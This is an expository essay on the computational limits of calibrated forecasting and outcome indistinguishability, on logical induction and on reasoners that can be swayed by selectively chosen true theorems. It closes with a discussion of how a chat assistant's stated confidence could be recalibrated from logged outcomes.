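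All of the tests run quickly. In networks of 1,000 people with cliques of up to 20, if counting $k$-cliques takes $n^{k/2}$ steps, each test takes about $n^3$, or a billion, steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A forecaster who keeps every advantage below 1/2,000 needs about $10^{30}$ steps. As in Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test, the tester can check an answer that he could not have found himself. In general, the lower bound on the forecaster's size is $d^{\,\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$, while the construction needs up to $d^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ for tests of polynomial size.

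Dwork and colleagues conclude that anyone who audits risk scores used in court should be able to query the program, not just see its past forecasts. Their result supports this in principle, because queries let an auditor with a fixed amount of computing power run much stronger tests. But the proof uses an artificial population, so it doesn't show how much more an auditor would find in real court data.

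### Does the assumption survive the results of 2026?

The exact assumption is that for some constant $\alpha>0$, no randomised algorithm can count the $k$-cliques in every network of $n$ people in fewer than order $n^{\alpha k}$ steps, so the exponent has to grow in proportion to $k$.

One of the main reasons to believe this has disappeared. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recounts how this hypothesis ruled out any algorithm that finds $k$-cliques with an exponent growing more slowly than $k$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an algorithm that refutes it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is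 Dead, Long Live SH*, these algorithms count all the solutions of a formula with $n$ variables in

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. That is slightly less than exponential, and it refutes the counting version of the hypothesis too.

The assumption about cliques could still be true without this support, and the known clique algorithms are consistent with it. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives the running time of the standard fast method as $n^{\omega k/3}$, where $\omega$ is the exponent for multiplying matrices. Since $\omega$ is known to be at most 9/4, this is at most $n^{0.75k}$. The paper's own result, obtained almost entirely by AI, speeds up the search for cliques in networks whose links join three or more people at once, but the exponent is still proportional to $k$. Brunner and colleagues note that, on $k\times k$ grids, another recent breakthrough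 on $k$-cliques improves only the constant in the exponent.

Stefan Szeider has proposed replacing the lost support with the hypothesis that, in networks arranged in a $k\times k$ grid, no algorithm can find a clique with one member from each row in $2^{o(k\log k)}$ steps. Molter reports that this hypothesis would again rule out exponents that grow more slowly than $k$, and that the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to contradict it. But it covers only deterministic algorithms, so the lower bound for forecasters would need a randomised version.

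If the clique assumption failed, a weaker result might still hold. For example, if the exponent grew only like $\sqrt k$, the same argument would show that the forecaster's computing time exceeds any fixed power of the tests' time once $k$ is large enough. Dwork and colleagues also prove a second lower bound from a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory have no fast randomised algorithm. If this assumption were false, 3-SAT would have a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and the algorithms known as of October 2026 are far slower than that. The second bound applies only when $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the case files get longer, and it uses a population that nobody knows how to sample efficiently.

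### Tests against an adversary who chooses the cases

In the online version, an adversary chooses each case and outcome, and a test compares the actual outcomes with those the forecasts would have produced. Write $A(x,a,p)=1$ if the test accepts case $x$ with outcome $a$ and forecast $p$, and 0 if it rejects. Its total advantage over $T$ rounds is then the size of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(A(x_t,1,p_t)-A(x_t,0,p_t)\bigr)(a_t-p_t).$$

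This is a sum of the forecaster's misses with weights of −1, 0 or 1. She can control it with the weighted scores she used for multicalibration. Each test now supplies its own scores, so she only has to adjust the tests' weights. Misses at different forecasts may cancel, so she can use as fine a grid as she likes, and with $N$ tests every total stays within order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. For a million forecasts and a million tests, this bound is about 0.004 per forecast, ignoring constants.

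Ordinary calibration fits the same formula. Its error on a grid of $m$ values is the largest total you can get from assigning a plus or minus sign to each value. There are $2^m$ assignments, so $\log N$ is about $m$ and the bound becomes $\sqrt{mT}$, which matches the noise term in Hart's proof.

Indistinguishable forecasts also help with decisions. One hospital may want to treat patients whose risk is above 10%, and another only those above 60%. Normally each would train its own model for its own costs. Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues showed in *Omnipredictors* (2022) that one multicalibrated forecaster can serve both. They call a forecaster an omnipredictor if acting on its forecasts does nearly as well as the best rule in a fixed collection, for every cost function in a large class.

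If outcomes were drawn from the forecasts themselves, no rule would have a lower average loss than acting on the forecasts. If the tests can measure loss and none can tell those outcomes from real ones, switching to real outcomes changes the average loss of any rule, including acting on the forecasts, by at most $\varepsilon$. The average loss from acting on the forecasts is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best competing rule.

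### Finding the test that fails

The construction by repeated correction gives no method for finding a failing test in step 2 other than trying them all. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration, showed that in general this search is as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning.

In that problem, a learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a class of rules for predicting the labels. If some rule in the class beats random guessing by a certain margin, the learner must find a rule that also beats it, though perhaps by a smaller margin. The problem is "agnostic" because the learner may not assume that any rule fits the labels well, and "weak" because a small improvement on guessing is enough.

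For example, suppose a forecaster says 50% for everyone, but the event happens 70% of the time in a group that makes up a fifth of the cases, and half the time elsewhere. Anyone who finds the group can then do better than coin tossing, because saying yes inside the group and tossing a coin outside it is right 54% of the time.

The search is very hard for some classes of rules. Suppose each case file contains 100 yes-or-no answers, and the event happens 90% of the time when the number of yeses among a secret selection of them is odd, and 10% of the time otherwise. There are about $10^{30}$ possible selections, and one that differs from the secret selection by a single answer typically predicts the event no better than a coin toss. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the difficulty of this problem. The search is easy for other classes, including any short list of rules. Dwork and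 colleagues note that if a class is learnable in this sense, multicalibrated forecasts are learnable too.

"Oracle-efficient" algorithms for multicalibration call a subroutine, the oracle, that finds the best group for any given data. They count each call as one step, however long the search takes, so they are practical only if the oracle runs quickly. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, they achieve rates corresponding to those of methods that go through every group.

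The amount of data is a smaller obstacle. Dwork and colleagues show that about $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(N/\varepsilon)$ cases with known outcomes are enough for $N$ tests. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants, about three million cases suffice for a million tests and about four million for a billion. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) replaces the logarithm with a measure of how varied the tests are, which can be finite even for an infinite collection of tests.

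Hu and colleagues also point out that a developer with little data can choose the tests that matter most. A self-driving car's obstacle detector with an error rate of 1% might be wrong about every serious obstruction, if these appear less than 1% of the time. Tests for serious obstructions would expose this. Passing them might also take less data than reducing every kind of error.

### The cost of beating the 2/3 exponent

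For ordinary calibration of yes-or-no forecasts, the forecaster can avoid such a search by using Foster's method and repeatedly halving the range to find two suitable midpoints. On a grid of 100 midpoints, this takes about seven checks per forecast, or about seven million for a million forecasts.

Going below the exponent of 2/3 takes far more computation. Dagan and colleagues' procedure needs the chance of the event as an input in every round. The forecaster that Zhang constructed in July 2026 supplies a made-up chance instead. In each round, it computes what the procedure would forecast for each chance on a grid of about $\sqrt T$ possible chances, then draws one of them at random and uses it as the input.

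For each forecast value, the forecaster keeps a balance, which is the total of the outcomes minus the total of the made-up chances over the rounds when it stated that value. It picks the odds for this draw so that, whatever the outcome, the sum of the squared balances grows on average by at most about a constant per round. The total calibration error is at most the procedure's error against the made-up chances plus the sum of the balances' absolute values. That sum stays small because the procedure uses few different forecast values.

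Zhang's bound on the total computing time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. For a million forecasts that is about $2\times10^{22}$ steps, ignoring constants, which would take a computer doing a billion steps per second more than 600,000 years. Much of this time goes to copying the procedure's entire history for every chance it tries, which Zhang did not try to speed up. The benefit is also tiny. The error bound is of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}\log T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant from the sign game. Dai and Fishelson found a value of 0.0343 for their version of the strategy. With that value, $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$ would be less than 3% smaller than $T^{2/3}$ at a million forecasts, and the factor of $\log T$ would more than cancel that gain.

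### Many possible outcomes

Even the weaker forms of calibration can be hard to compute when there are many possible outcomes. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Elad Hazan and Sham Kakade, 2012) shows this for weak calibration, a close relative of smooth calibration. The argument uses forecasts that influence what they predict, like the traffic forecasts that drivers read before choosing a route. If the players in a game read a forecast of everyone's moves and each responds in their own best interest, a forecast that comes true is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

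A weakly calibrated forecaster must eventually come close to such a forecast. If it did so quickly and efficiently, it would be a fast method for finding approximate Nash equilibria, and every problem in the class PPAD would have a fast solution. Hazan and Kakade considered this unlikely. Their result doesn't conflict with the simple method for keeping calibration distance low, because that method handles only yes-or-no events.

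Grid methods also need too many rounds when there are many outcomes. With $n$ outcomes, they take about $(1/\varepsilon)^{n+1}$ rounds to bring the error per forecast down to $\varepsilon$. They have to keep a record for every possible forecast on the grid, and there are about four trillion ways to assign whole-number percentages to just ten outcomes. *High Dimensional Online Calibration in Polynomial Time* (Binghui Peng, 2025) gives a different method that takes $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ rounds, which is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$. It chooses at random among several simple forecasters, each of which reports how often every outcome occurred in a recent stretch of rounds.

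With ten outcomes, an error of 0.1, and the hidden constants set to 1, Peng's method needs $10^{100}$ rounds, while the grid needs only $10^{11}$. With a thousand outcomes, Peng's method needs $10^{300}$ rounds and the grid needs $10^{1001}$, so Peng's method is better but still useless in practice.

Maxwell Fishelson and colleagues obtained the same guarantee in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025), using an algorithm that also works for other kinds of forecasts. They proved that when there are enough possible outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of $1/\varepsilon$. Peng's own lower bound, $n^{\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, had allowed for methods that need far fewer rounds.

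### The costs side by side

The table omits constants and, in the error column, most logarithmic factors. "Hidden draws" means that the adversary chooses the outcome without knowing which forecast was drawn, though it may know the probability of each.

| Notion | Error | Computing cost | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, yes-or-no events | $T^{2/3}$ in total | about $\log T$ steps per forecast | hidden draws |
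| The same, with Zhang's forecaster | slightly below $T^{2/3}$ in total | $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps in all | hidden draws |
| Calibration distance, yes-or-no events | $\sqrt T$ in total | about $\log T$ steps per forecast | nothing; forecasts may leak |
| Multicalibration with $N$ groups | $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log N}$ in total | at least $N$ steps per forecast | hidden draws; groups fixed in advance |
| The same, oracle-efficient | about $T^{2/3}$ in total | calls to the oracle | a subroutine that finds the worst group |
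| $N$ online tests that see the forecasts | $\sqrt{T\log N}$ in total | at least $N$ steps per forecast | hidden draws; tests fixed in advance |
| Indistinguishability, sample access | $\varepsilon$ per test | program of size $s/\varepsilon^2$, plus the search for failing tests | fixed population |
| Indistinguishability, oracle access | $\varepsilon$ per test | at least $d^{\,\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ in the worst case | fixed population; counting $k$-cliques takes $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps |
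| Calibration, $n$ outcomes | $\varepsilon$ per forecast | $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ rounds | hidden draws |
| Weak calibration, many outcomes | low | no efficient method | PPAD problems have no fast solutions |

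## Can a speaker who says only true things mislead a reasoner at will?

A speaker who says only true things can easily mislead a listener who takes each statement at face value. If the listener knows how the speaker chooses what to say, he can't move her beliefs in his favour on average. In mathematics, however, he can pick theorems that drive a belief as high or as low as he likes, if she updates on them by Bayes' rule and a computer can calculate her probabilities. Reasoners that work differently can resist this, but their protection either covers few statements or works only in the very long run.

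### Four heads

Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 80% of the time, and a listener thinks the two equally likely. A speaker shows the listener four tosses, all heads. An 80% coin gives four heads in a row 41% of the time and a fair coin 6% of the time. If she takes the tosses at face value, her belief that this is the 80% coin should rise from 50% to 87%.

Now suppose he tossed the coin ten times and always shows her four heads if he gets at least four. That happens 99.9% of the time with the 80% coin and 83% of the time with the fair one, so seeing four heads should raise her belief that it is the 80% coin only to 55%. If his rule is instead to show every head he gets, four heads mean the other six tosses were tails, and her belief should fall to 3%.

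So she has to condition on the fact that he showed her the heads, not just on the heads. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes this point with a similar coin. The same report of three heads gives odds of 8 to 1 for one kind of coin or 16 to 1 against it, depending on the speaker's rule. The same goes for a game show host who opens an empty door and offers the contestant a chance to switch. The contestant should switch if he always opens an empty door, but not if he opens one only when her first choice was right.

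A listener who ignores the selection will be badly calibrated. Given 1,000 coins, half of each kind, the speaker with ten tosses of each can show four heads for about 914. The listener says 87% each time, so she expects 793 of those coins to be 80% coins, but only 500 are, a calibration error of 293.

If she knows his rule, she says 55% for those 914 coins and about 0.5% for the other 86, where his failure to produce four heads is strong evidence of which kind of coin it is. Her average belief stays at 50%.

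The end of a speech is also evidence. If the speaker reveals the coin flips that landed heads one at a time until he runs out, the reasoner's belief should rise slightly with each one and drop when he stops, as Yudkowsky explains in a reply to a reader.

| Heads shown so far | Belief while he may have more | Belief once he stops |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 3% |
| 6 | 72% | 30% |
| 8 | 93% | 87% |

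Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome facts. Two opposed speakers can correct for each other's selection, which is the theory behind courtroom trials. If one shows all the heads and the other all the tails, the listener sees all ten tosses. This works less well for questions with more than two sides.

### Pushing a belief around with true theorems

The listener could do these sums because she knew how each coin behaves. But mathematical statements have consequences that she hasn't worked out, and a speaker can exploit that.

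The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski calls a reasoner "trollable" if someone can raise and lower her probabilities at will by choosing which true statements to prove to her. The simplest version of his theorem, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns a reasoner who updates on theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It assumes that a computer can calculate her probabilities exactly, that they respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that she gives no theorem a probability of zero. The speaker can then push her probability for any statement $x$ she is unsure of as close to 0 or 1 as he likes.

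To push it down, he needs a theorem $t$ that she thinks is at most 50% likely if $x$ is true. There must be one, because otherwise, assuming $x$, she would give every theorem more than 50% and every refutable statement less than 50%. A program could then tell theorems from refutable statements by checking whether her probability is above or below 50%. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements, a result closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

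He then proves to her that $x$ implies $t$. This is true for a dull reason: $t$ is a theorem, so anything implies it. But she doesn't know that, and she treats the implication as news about $x$. It rules out the cases where $x$ is true and $t$ is false, and none of the cases where $x$ is false. Her new odds on $x$ are therefore

$$\frac{P(x\text{ and }t)}{P(\text{not }x)}=P(t\mid x)\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not }x)}\;\le\;\frac12\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not }x)} .$$

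Suppose she gives $x$ a 50% chance and thinks $t$ is 40% likely if $x$ is true. Learning that $x$ implies $t$ rules out the case where $x$ is true and $t$ is false, to which she gave a 30% chance. That leaves 20 percentage points on $x$ being true and 50 on its being false, so her belief in $x$ falls to 20/70, or about 29%.

After each update she still meets the conditions of the theorem, so he can do it again. Ten well-chosen theorems lower her belief in $x$ from 50% to about 0.1%. To raise it again, he uses the same trick on the negation of $x$, and twenty theorems take her from 0.1% to 99.9%. Something similar happens to human mathematicians. The axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite sets, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. People who learn this may come to doubt the axiom.

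The trick ruins the reasoner's calibration even if she learns every outcome. The speaker picks a theorem she doubts, pushes her belief in it down to 0.1%, asks for her forecast, proves the theorem, and repeats this with another. Over 1,000 rounds, her forecasts imply that one theorem will be true, but all 1,000 are, so her total error is 999. Dawid's adversary, who chooses each outcome to contradict the forecast, can guarantee only half as much error. A forecaster who ignored the mathematics and used Foster's randomised method would stay calibrated, as long as the speaker couldn't see the random draws.

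The speaker can do this without searching for good theorems. If he goes through all of them in a fixed order, proving each time that $x$ implies the next one, the listener's odds on $x$ shrink by a factor equal to her probability, given $x$, that all the theorems so far are true. If this factor stayed above some positive number forever, a program could use her probabilities to draw, with a positive chance of success, a complete and consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic. No program can do that, so the factor goes to zero. The listener can have far more computing power than the speaker and still be unable to stop this, since she is safe only from theorems she has already proved herself.

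No program can recognise all the consequences of $x$ from the start, though that would be the obvious remedy. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if a reasoner must be certain of every truth of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can even define her probabilities. If the requirements are based on what is provable instead, a formula can define her probabilities, but still no program can calculate them.

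### A reasoner who can't be pushed all the way

Demski had also shown that the trick still works if the reasoner updates on a theorem's provability instead of the theorem itself. Sam Eisenstat then found a Bayesian reasoner who escapes the trick, and Demski describes her in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Like the careful listener in the coin example, she updates on the fact that she was shown the theorem.

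The reasoner gives every statement $x$ a positive weight $\mu(x)$, with the weights adding up to 1. She imagines a sequence of statements, each drawn at random according to these weights and redrawn if it contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Her probability for $x$ is the chance that $x$ appears somewhere in the sequence. When someone proves a fifth theorem to her, she updates on "the fifth statement in the sequence is this theorem".

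As long as the announcements so far haven't settled $x$, the next one could be $x$ itself, or its negation. Therefore

$$\mu(x)\;\le\;P(x)\;\le\;1-\mu(\text{not }x),$$

whatever the speaker has proved and in whatever order.

A toy example shows why the implications can lower the reasoner's belief in $x$ only so far. Let $x$ and its negation each have a weight of 10%, and divide the other 80% equally among ten statements $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ and their negations. The speaker proves that $x$ implies each of the ten. Drawing the negation of any $t_i$ would then refute $x$, but these negations have a total weight of only 40%. At every draw, the chance of settling $x$ as true is therefore at least a fifth of the chance of settling it as false, so the reasoner's belief in $x$ can't fall below 1/6, or 17%. If an ordinary Bayesian treated the ten statements as independent coin tosses, her belief in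 $x$ would fall to 0.1%.

Her beliefs also converge, even about statements that nobody ever proves or refutes. Take a finite set of statements so large that she will almost certainly draw $x$ or its negation before anything outside the set. After enough announcements, she has learned every logical relation within the set that she will ever learn, and news about statements outside it hardly affects her belief about $x$. The limit depends only on which theorems she eventually hears, not on their order.

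But the bound protects few statements. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 statements can have a weight of 1% or more. For all the others, the bound doesn't prevent the speaker from pushing the reasoner's belief below 1%. A smaller margin protects more statements, but always a finite number. This is awkward in arithmetic, where one claim often has infinitely many versions (about 1, about 2, about 3 and so on) and there is no reason to favor a few of them.

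Eisenstat's reasoner is also a poor learner. However one-sided the announcements have been, she expects nature to go back to drawing from the same weights. Many mathematicians doubt that P = NP, the claim that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, partly because so many ways it could have been true have failed. Eisenstat's reasoner gives little weight to that kind of argument.

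Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to make the reasoner learn more. Ideally, she would notice that a program has listed only true statements so far and start trusting it. But a program that runs forever might list $x$ at any time or never, so she can't work out her probability for $x$ within a known time. Appel replaces such programs with quick checks that accept or reject a finite list of statements, and lets the reasoner keep those that have accepted every theorem so far. The proposal is flawed, as Appel points out, because a check can end up rejecting both $x$ and its negation, so the reasoner comes to expect that even a reliable pattern will fail at some point.

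### Can she trust an honest speaker?

In 2020 Demski put forward a more general obstacle, as a conjecture with a sketch of a proof. It concerns a listener who does what the coin example recommends and reasons about why the speaker says what he says. Demski argues that she can't meet all of these conditions at once:

- **Honesty.** She is certain that whatever the speaker says is true.
- **Rich hypotheses.** She gives some probability to his working through any list of statements that a program could produce.
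- **Minimal consistency.** Her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computability.** A program can calculate her probabilities.

Suppose the speaker recites theorems of Peano arithmetic to a reasoner who trusts him, and after a while she is 60% sure that he is going through all of them and nothing else. She must then think it at least 60% likely that he will recite any given theorem at some point. Since she trusts him, she must already give the theorem itself a probability of at least 60%, and its negation at most 40%. A program that calculated her probabilities could therefore tell theorems from refutable statements (those whose negations are theorems), which no program can do.

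This is surprising because the speaker's rule is simple. The reasoner may be able to predict the speaker's next sentence perfectly, and she goes wrong only in connecting what he will say with what is true. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids this error by giving up rich hypotheses.

One critic replied that the problem comes from assuming the reasoner can see now everything that an endless process will ever produce, and has little to do with honesty or selection. Demski answered that Bayesian probability requires this assumption. If a hypothesis implies a statement, the reasoner must give that statement a conditional probability of 1 from the start and can't work it out later. But he agreed that the argument is mainly a problem for strict Bayesians, and that as research it is best read as a negative result about teaching Eisenstat's reasoner to learn more.

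Another reader gave an everyday example in which two political camps each report selected truths through sources of unknown reliability. The reader argued that anyone who believes one camp will trust its sources and distrust the other's, and that working out the rational opinion can take an impractical amount of computation. The reader accepted that good approximations are feasible when no probability in the calculation is too close to 0 or 1, and attributed the difficulty to having two mutually exclusive belief systems, which makes it hard to tell when to switch. A critic objected that people can often check a law or a court ruling for themselves.

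### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that the reasoner update by Bayes' rule. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

The reasoner runs a market. Each statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true, and her probability for the statement is the price at which she will buy or sell the share. Every day she posts new prices, and a separate process publishes more theorems. A trader is a strategy for placing orders based on the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and its orders must change continuously with the prices.

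Suppose she always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is published, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day and its total gain grows without limit. It risked only what it spent before the proof. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. She is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits her prices.

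Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can achieve this for any process that publishes theorems, provided a program can also generate that process. Their algorithm gives every trader a budget and a small share in one fund, then looks for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices. Continuity is also why a defensive forecaster can always find a forecast at which Skeptic makes no profit.

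This stops a speaker from pushing her beliefs up and down forever. If he kept moving a price between 30 and 70 cents, a trader could buy at 30, sell at 70 and earn 40 cents on every swing. So every price eventually settles, though it may swing widely many times first. If the theorems never decide a statement, its price settles at some distance from 0 and 1 that depends on how complicated the statement is.

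Unlike Eisenstat's reasoner, a logical inductor learns patterns, often long before it sees a proof. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to expect one of those outputs from each new run before the run finishes. If nobody can efficiently predict certain far-off digits of π, it learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7.

### Good forecasts that look terrible

Suppose she prices one new statement a day, and the theorems eventually settle each one. If the statements she prices at about 70 cents turned out true 80% of the time, a trader could buy them all and earn about 10 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to prove that if the frequency of truth among statements priced near 70 cents converges, it converges to about 70%. If it keeps fluctuating, it still returns to about 70% repeatedly.

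A second theorem covers bias, the average gap between her prices and the truth. It applies whenever an efficient rule selects infinitely many of her forecasts based on the prices so far, as long as the rule varies continuously with those prices. The bias on these forecasts keeps returning to zero, and if it converges, it converges to zero. These rules resemble the groups in multicalibration, except that she doesn't need a list of them in advance.

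"Again and again" allows very bad stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on. The statements in each cluster are all true if a certain digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. The digits are so far out that the reasoner can't calculate them in time, so 50% is the sensible probability for every statement.

Suppose the cluster of a million comes out true. She has now made 1,111,111 forecasts of 50%, and at least 90% of the statements were true, so her calibration error is at least 444,444, or 0.4 per forecast. If the next cluster, of ten million, comes out false, at most 10% of all the statements so far are true, and the error is still at least 0.4 per forecast. There is no adversary here, and a better forecaster with the same computing time would also have said 50%.

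She lacks feedback, because a single unknown digit decides a million outcomes and she learns it only after making all million forecasts. If she learned whether the first statement in a cluster was true before forecasting the second, she could get the rest right. A third theorem shows that her bias does shrink to zero, and stays there, on any selection of forecasts where an efficient program can work out each outcome before the next forecast is due. In the forecasting game, both players see every outcome immediately, so clusters like these can't mislead the forecaster.

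### Statements about their own price

Some mathematical statements reverse every forecast, as Dawid's adversary does, even though nobody chooses the outcome. For each day $n$, logicians can construct a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. Everyone should buy at any price below that, because the share will pay a dollar, and sell at 80 cents or more, because the share is then worthless.

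Garrabrant and colleagues prove that her prices for such statements converge to 80 cents. They compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, you have reason to expect that you won't, and vice versa, so your belief is driven towards 80%. Her prices end up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it.

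She is still badly calibrated by the ordinary measure. Whenever 80% of the statements so far have been true, her price has been just under 80 cents for every true one and at or just above 80 cents for every false one. Each true statement adds a surplus of about 0.2 and each false one a shortfall of about 0.8. These can't cancel, because true and false statements never share a price, so the error is about $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$ per forecast. Someone who reads her prices only to the nearest cent would see a record of 80% forecasts that came true 80% of the time. A defensive forecaster facing Dawid's adversary ends up in the same position.

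### How long does it take?

These theorems describe what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can calculate how long that takes for every statement. Suppose a program could calculate, for each provable statement and each level below 100%, a day after which the reasoner's probability for the statement must exceed that level. To find out whether a statement is provable, you could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day past one of these deadlines when the probability was still too low. The probability of an unprovable statement settles below 100%, so it would be too low after some deadline, and one of the two searches would always succeed. You could then decide whether any statement is provable, which no program can do for every statement.

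This rules out a timetable that works for every question, though some narrower class of questions may still have a good one. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and its convergence bounds as poor. Its calibration theorems don't bound the error after any given number of forecasts. Foster's method does have such a bound, of order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ forecasts, but only when each outcome arrives before the next forecast is due.

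## Which of these guarantees can a chat assistant use?

A chat assistant can use several of these guarantees if its operator records outcomes across many conversations and uses them to correct the assistant's stated confidence. They provide almost no assurance within a single conversation. Even with a large record, they apply only to the average over all users and to outcomes as reported, so an attacker can distort the confidence levels shown to other users.

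### What the theorems require

| Condition | When an assistant meets it | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports each outcome truthfully | forecasts with a date, such as tomorrow's rain; code that the operator runs against its own tests | questions that nobody ever settles; outcomes that users report as they like |
| The forecaster uses its past record | a log carries over from one conversation to the next | every conversation starts with an empty record |
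| There are many forecasts | 100,000 settled questions from all users | 20 questions in one chat |
| The adversary fixes the outcome before seeing the forecast | the answer is already right or wrong when the user reads the confidence | the user decides afterwards whether to finish her draft |
| The forecaster knows the groups in advance | subject, language, age of the account | "questions this assistant gets wrong" |

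A deployed model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay the same from one conversation to the next. Fixed weights don't by themselves prevent calibration. Foster's method is also a fixed rule, and it stays calibrated by applying that rule to a growing record of forecasts and outcomes. A model without such a record can't use its errors with earlier users to correct its later forecasts.

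The theorems also assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but a busy assistant makes many more forecasts before it learns the outcome of any one. The operator can handle this delay by running several copies of the method in rotation. If every outcome arrives fewer than 100 forecasts later, 100 copies are enough, because each copy then receives all its earlier outcomes before its next turn. But out of 100,000 forecasts each copy makes only 1,000, so the guaranteed bound on error per forecast rises from about 2% to 10%.

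For events that the user controls, the assistant has to fall back on smooth calibration or calibration distance, which tolerate leaked forecasts.

A user can also distort the calibration record by regenerating an answer until it suits him. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and states 80% confidence. A user who wants a wrong answer will get one after five tries on average. If the operator logs only the last answer each time, every answer logged at 80% confidence will be wrong. The operator therefore has to log and score every answer, including those the user discarded.

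### A correction layer outside the model

An operator could meet most of these conditions by adding a layer of software between the model and its users:

1. The model answers a question and gives its own confidence, say 90%.
2. The layer looks up how often answers with similar confidence were right, and uses Foster's randomised method to choose the number that the user sees, say 75%.
3. It stores this number with the question and treats repeats as the same forecast, so that the user can't ask for a new draw.
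4. When a reliable source settles whether the answer was right, the layer adds the outcome to its record.

With 100,000 settled questions in a single record, the exponent of 2/3 gives a total error of about 2,150, or 2 percentage points per forecast, ignoring constants. If the layer keeps separate records for ten bands of model confidence, with 10,000 questions in each, the error rises to nearly 5 points per forecast. The bands are still worth having, because with a single record the layer could stay calibrated while ignoring what the model knows. If users can see the forecast before they settle the outcome, the simple deterministic method from 2024 keeps the calibration distance over all 100,000 questions to at most 633, or 0.6 points per forecast.

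Corrections of this kind work well on honest data. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tests Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the actual chance of being right. Fitted to half of a set of labelled answers and tested on the other half, the curve reduced the calibration error of the small model Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, from 0.568 to 0.008. But the curve stays fixed after fitting, so it offers no protection if someone changes the mix of questions.

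*MARGIN* (2026) describes a correction that keeps learning as outcomes arrive. It leaves the models fixed and updates a record for each combination of model and confidence band. The paper's theorem concerns the bias of these updates and doesn't guarantee calibration against an adversary.

*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) tests methods closer to the theory, though on an image classifier. The experiment replays 10,000 test images in 100 different orders, for a stream of a million forecasts. Recalibration greatly improved the classifier's calibration, even though the theory doesn't directly cover this task. But recalibration alone had a worse Brier score than calibeating or the two methods combined.

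### Saying "I don't know"

For language models, an adversarial guarantee already exists for a simpler task, deciding when to withhold an answer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a method in which the operator chooses an acceptable error rate, say 10%. For each question, the system scores the model's confidence in its answer and draws a threshold at random from 1,000 possible values. It shows the answer if the score reaches the threshold and shows "I don't know" otherwise. The only feedback it needs is a thumbs up or down on the answers it shows.

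The system learns which thresholds to favour by assigning penalties. A wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, a right answer gets 0, and "I don't know" gets slightly more than 0.1. A standard learning algorithm keeps the total penalty close to that of the best single threshold. One of the thresholds is so high that the system always says "I don't know", so the total can't be much higher than 0.1 per question.

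Suppose the system answers 600 of 1,000 questions. The 400 it declines count as about 40 errors, and the total is at most about 100, so at most about 60 of its answers are wrong, or 10% of the 600.

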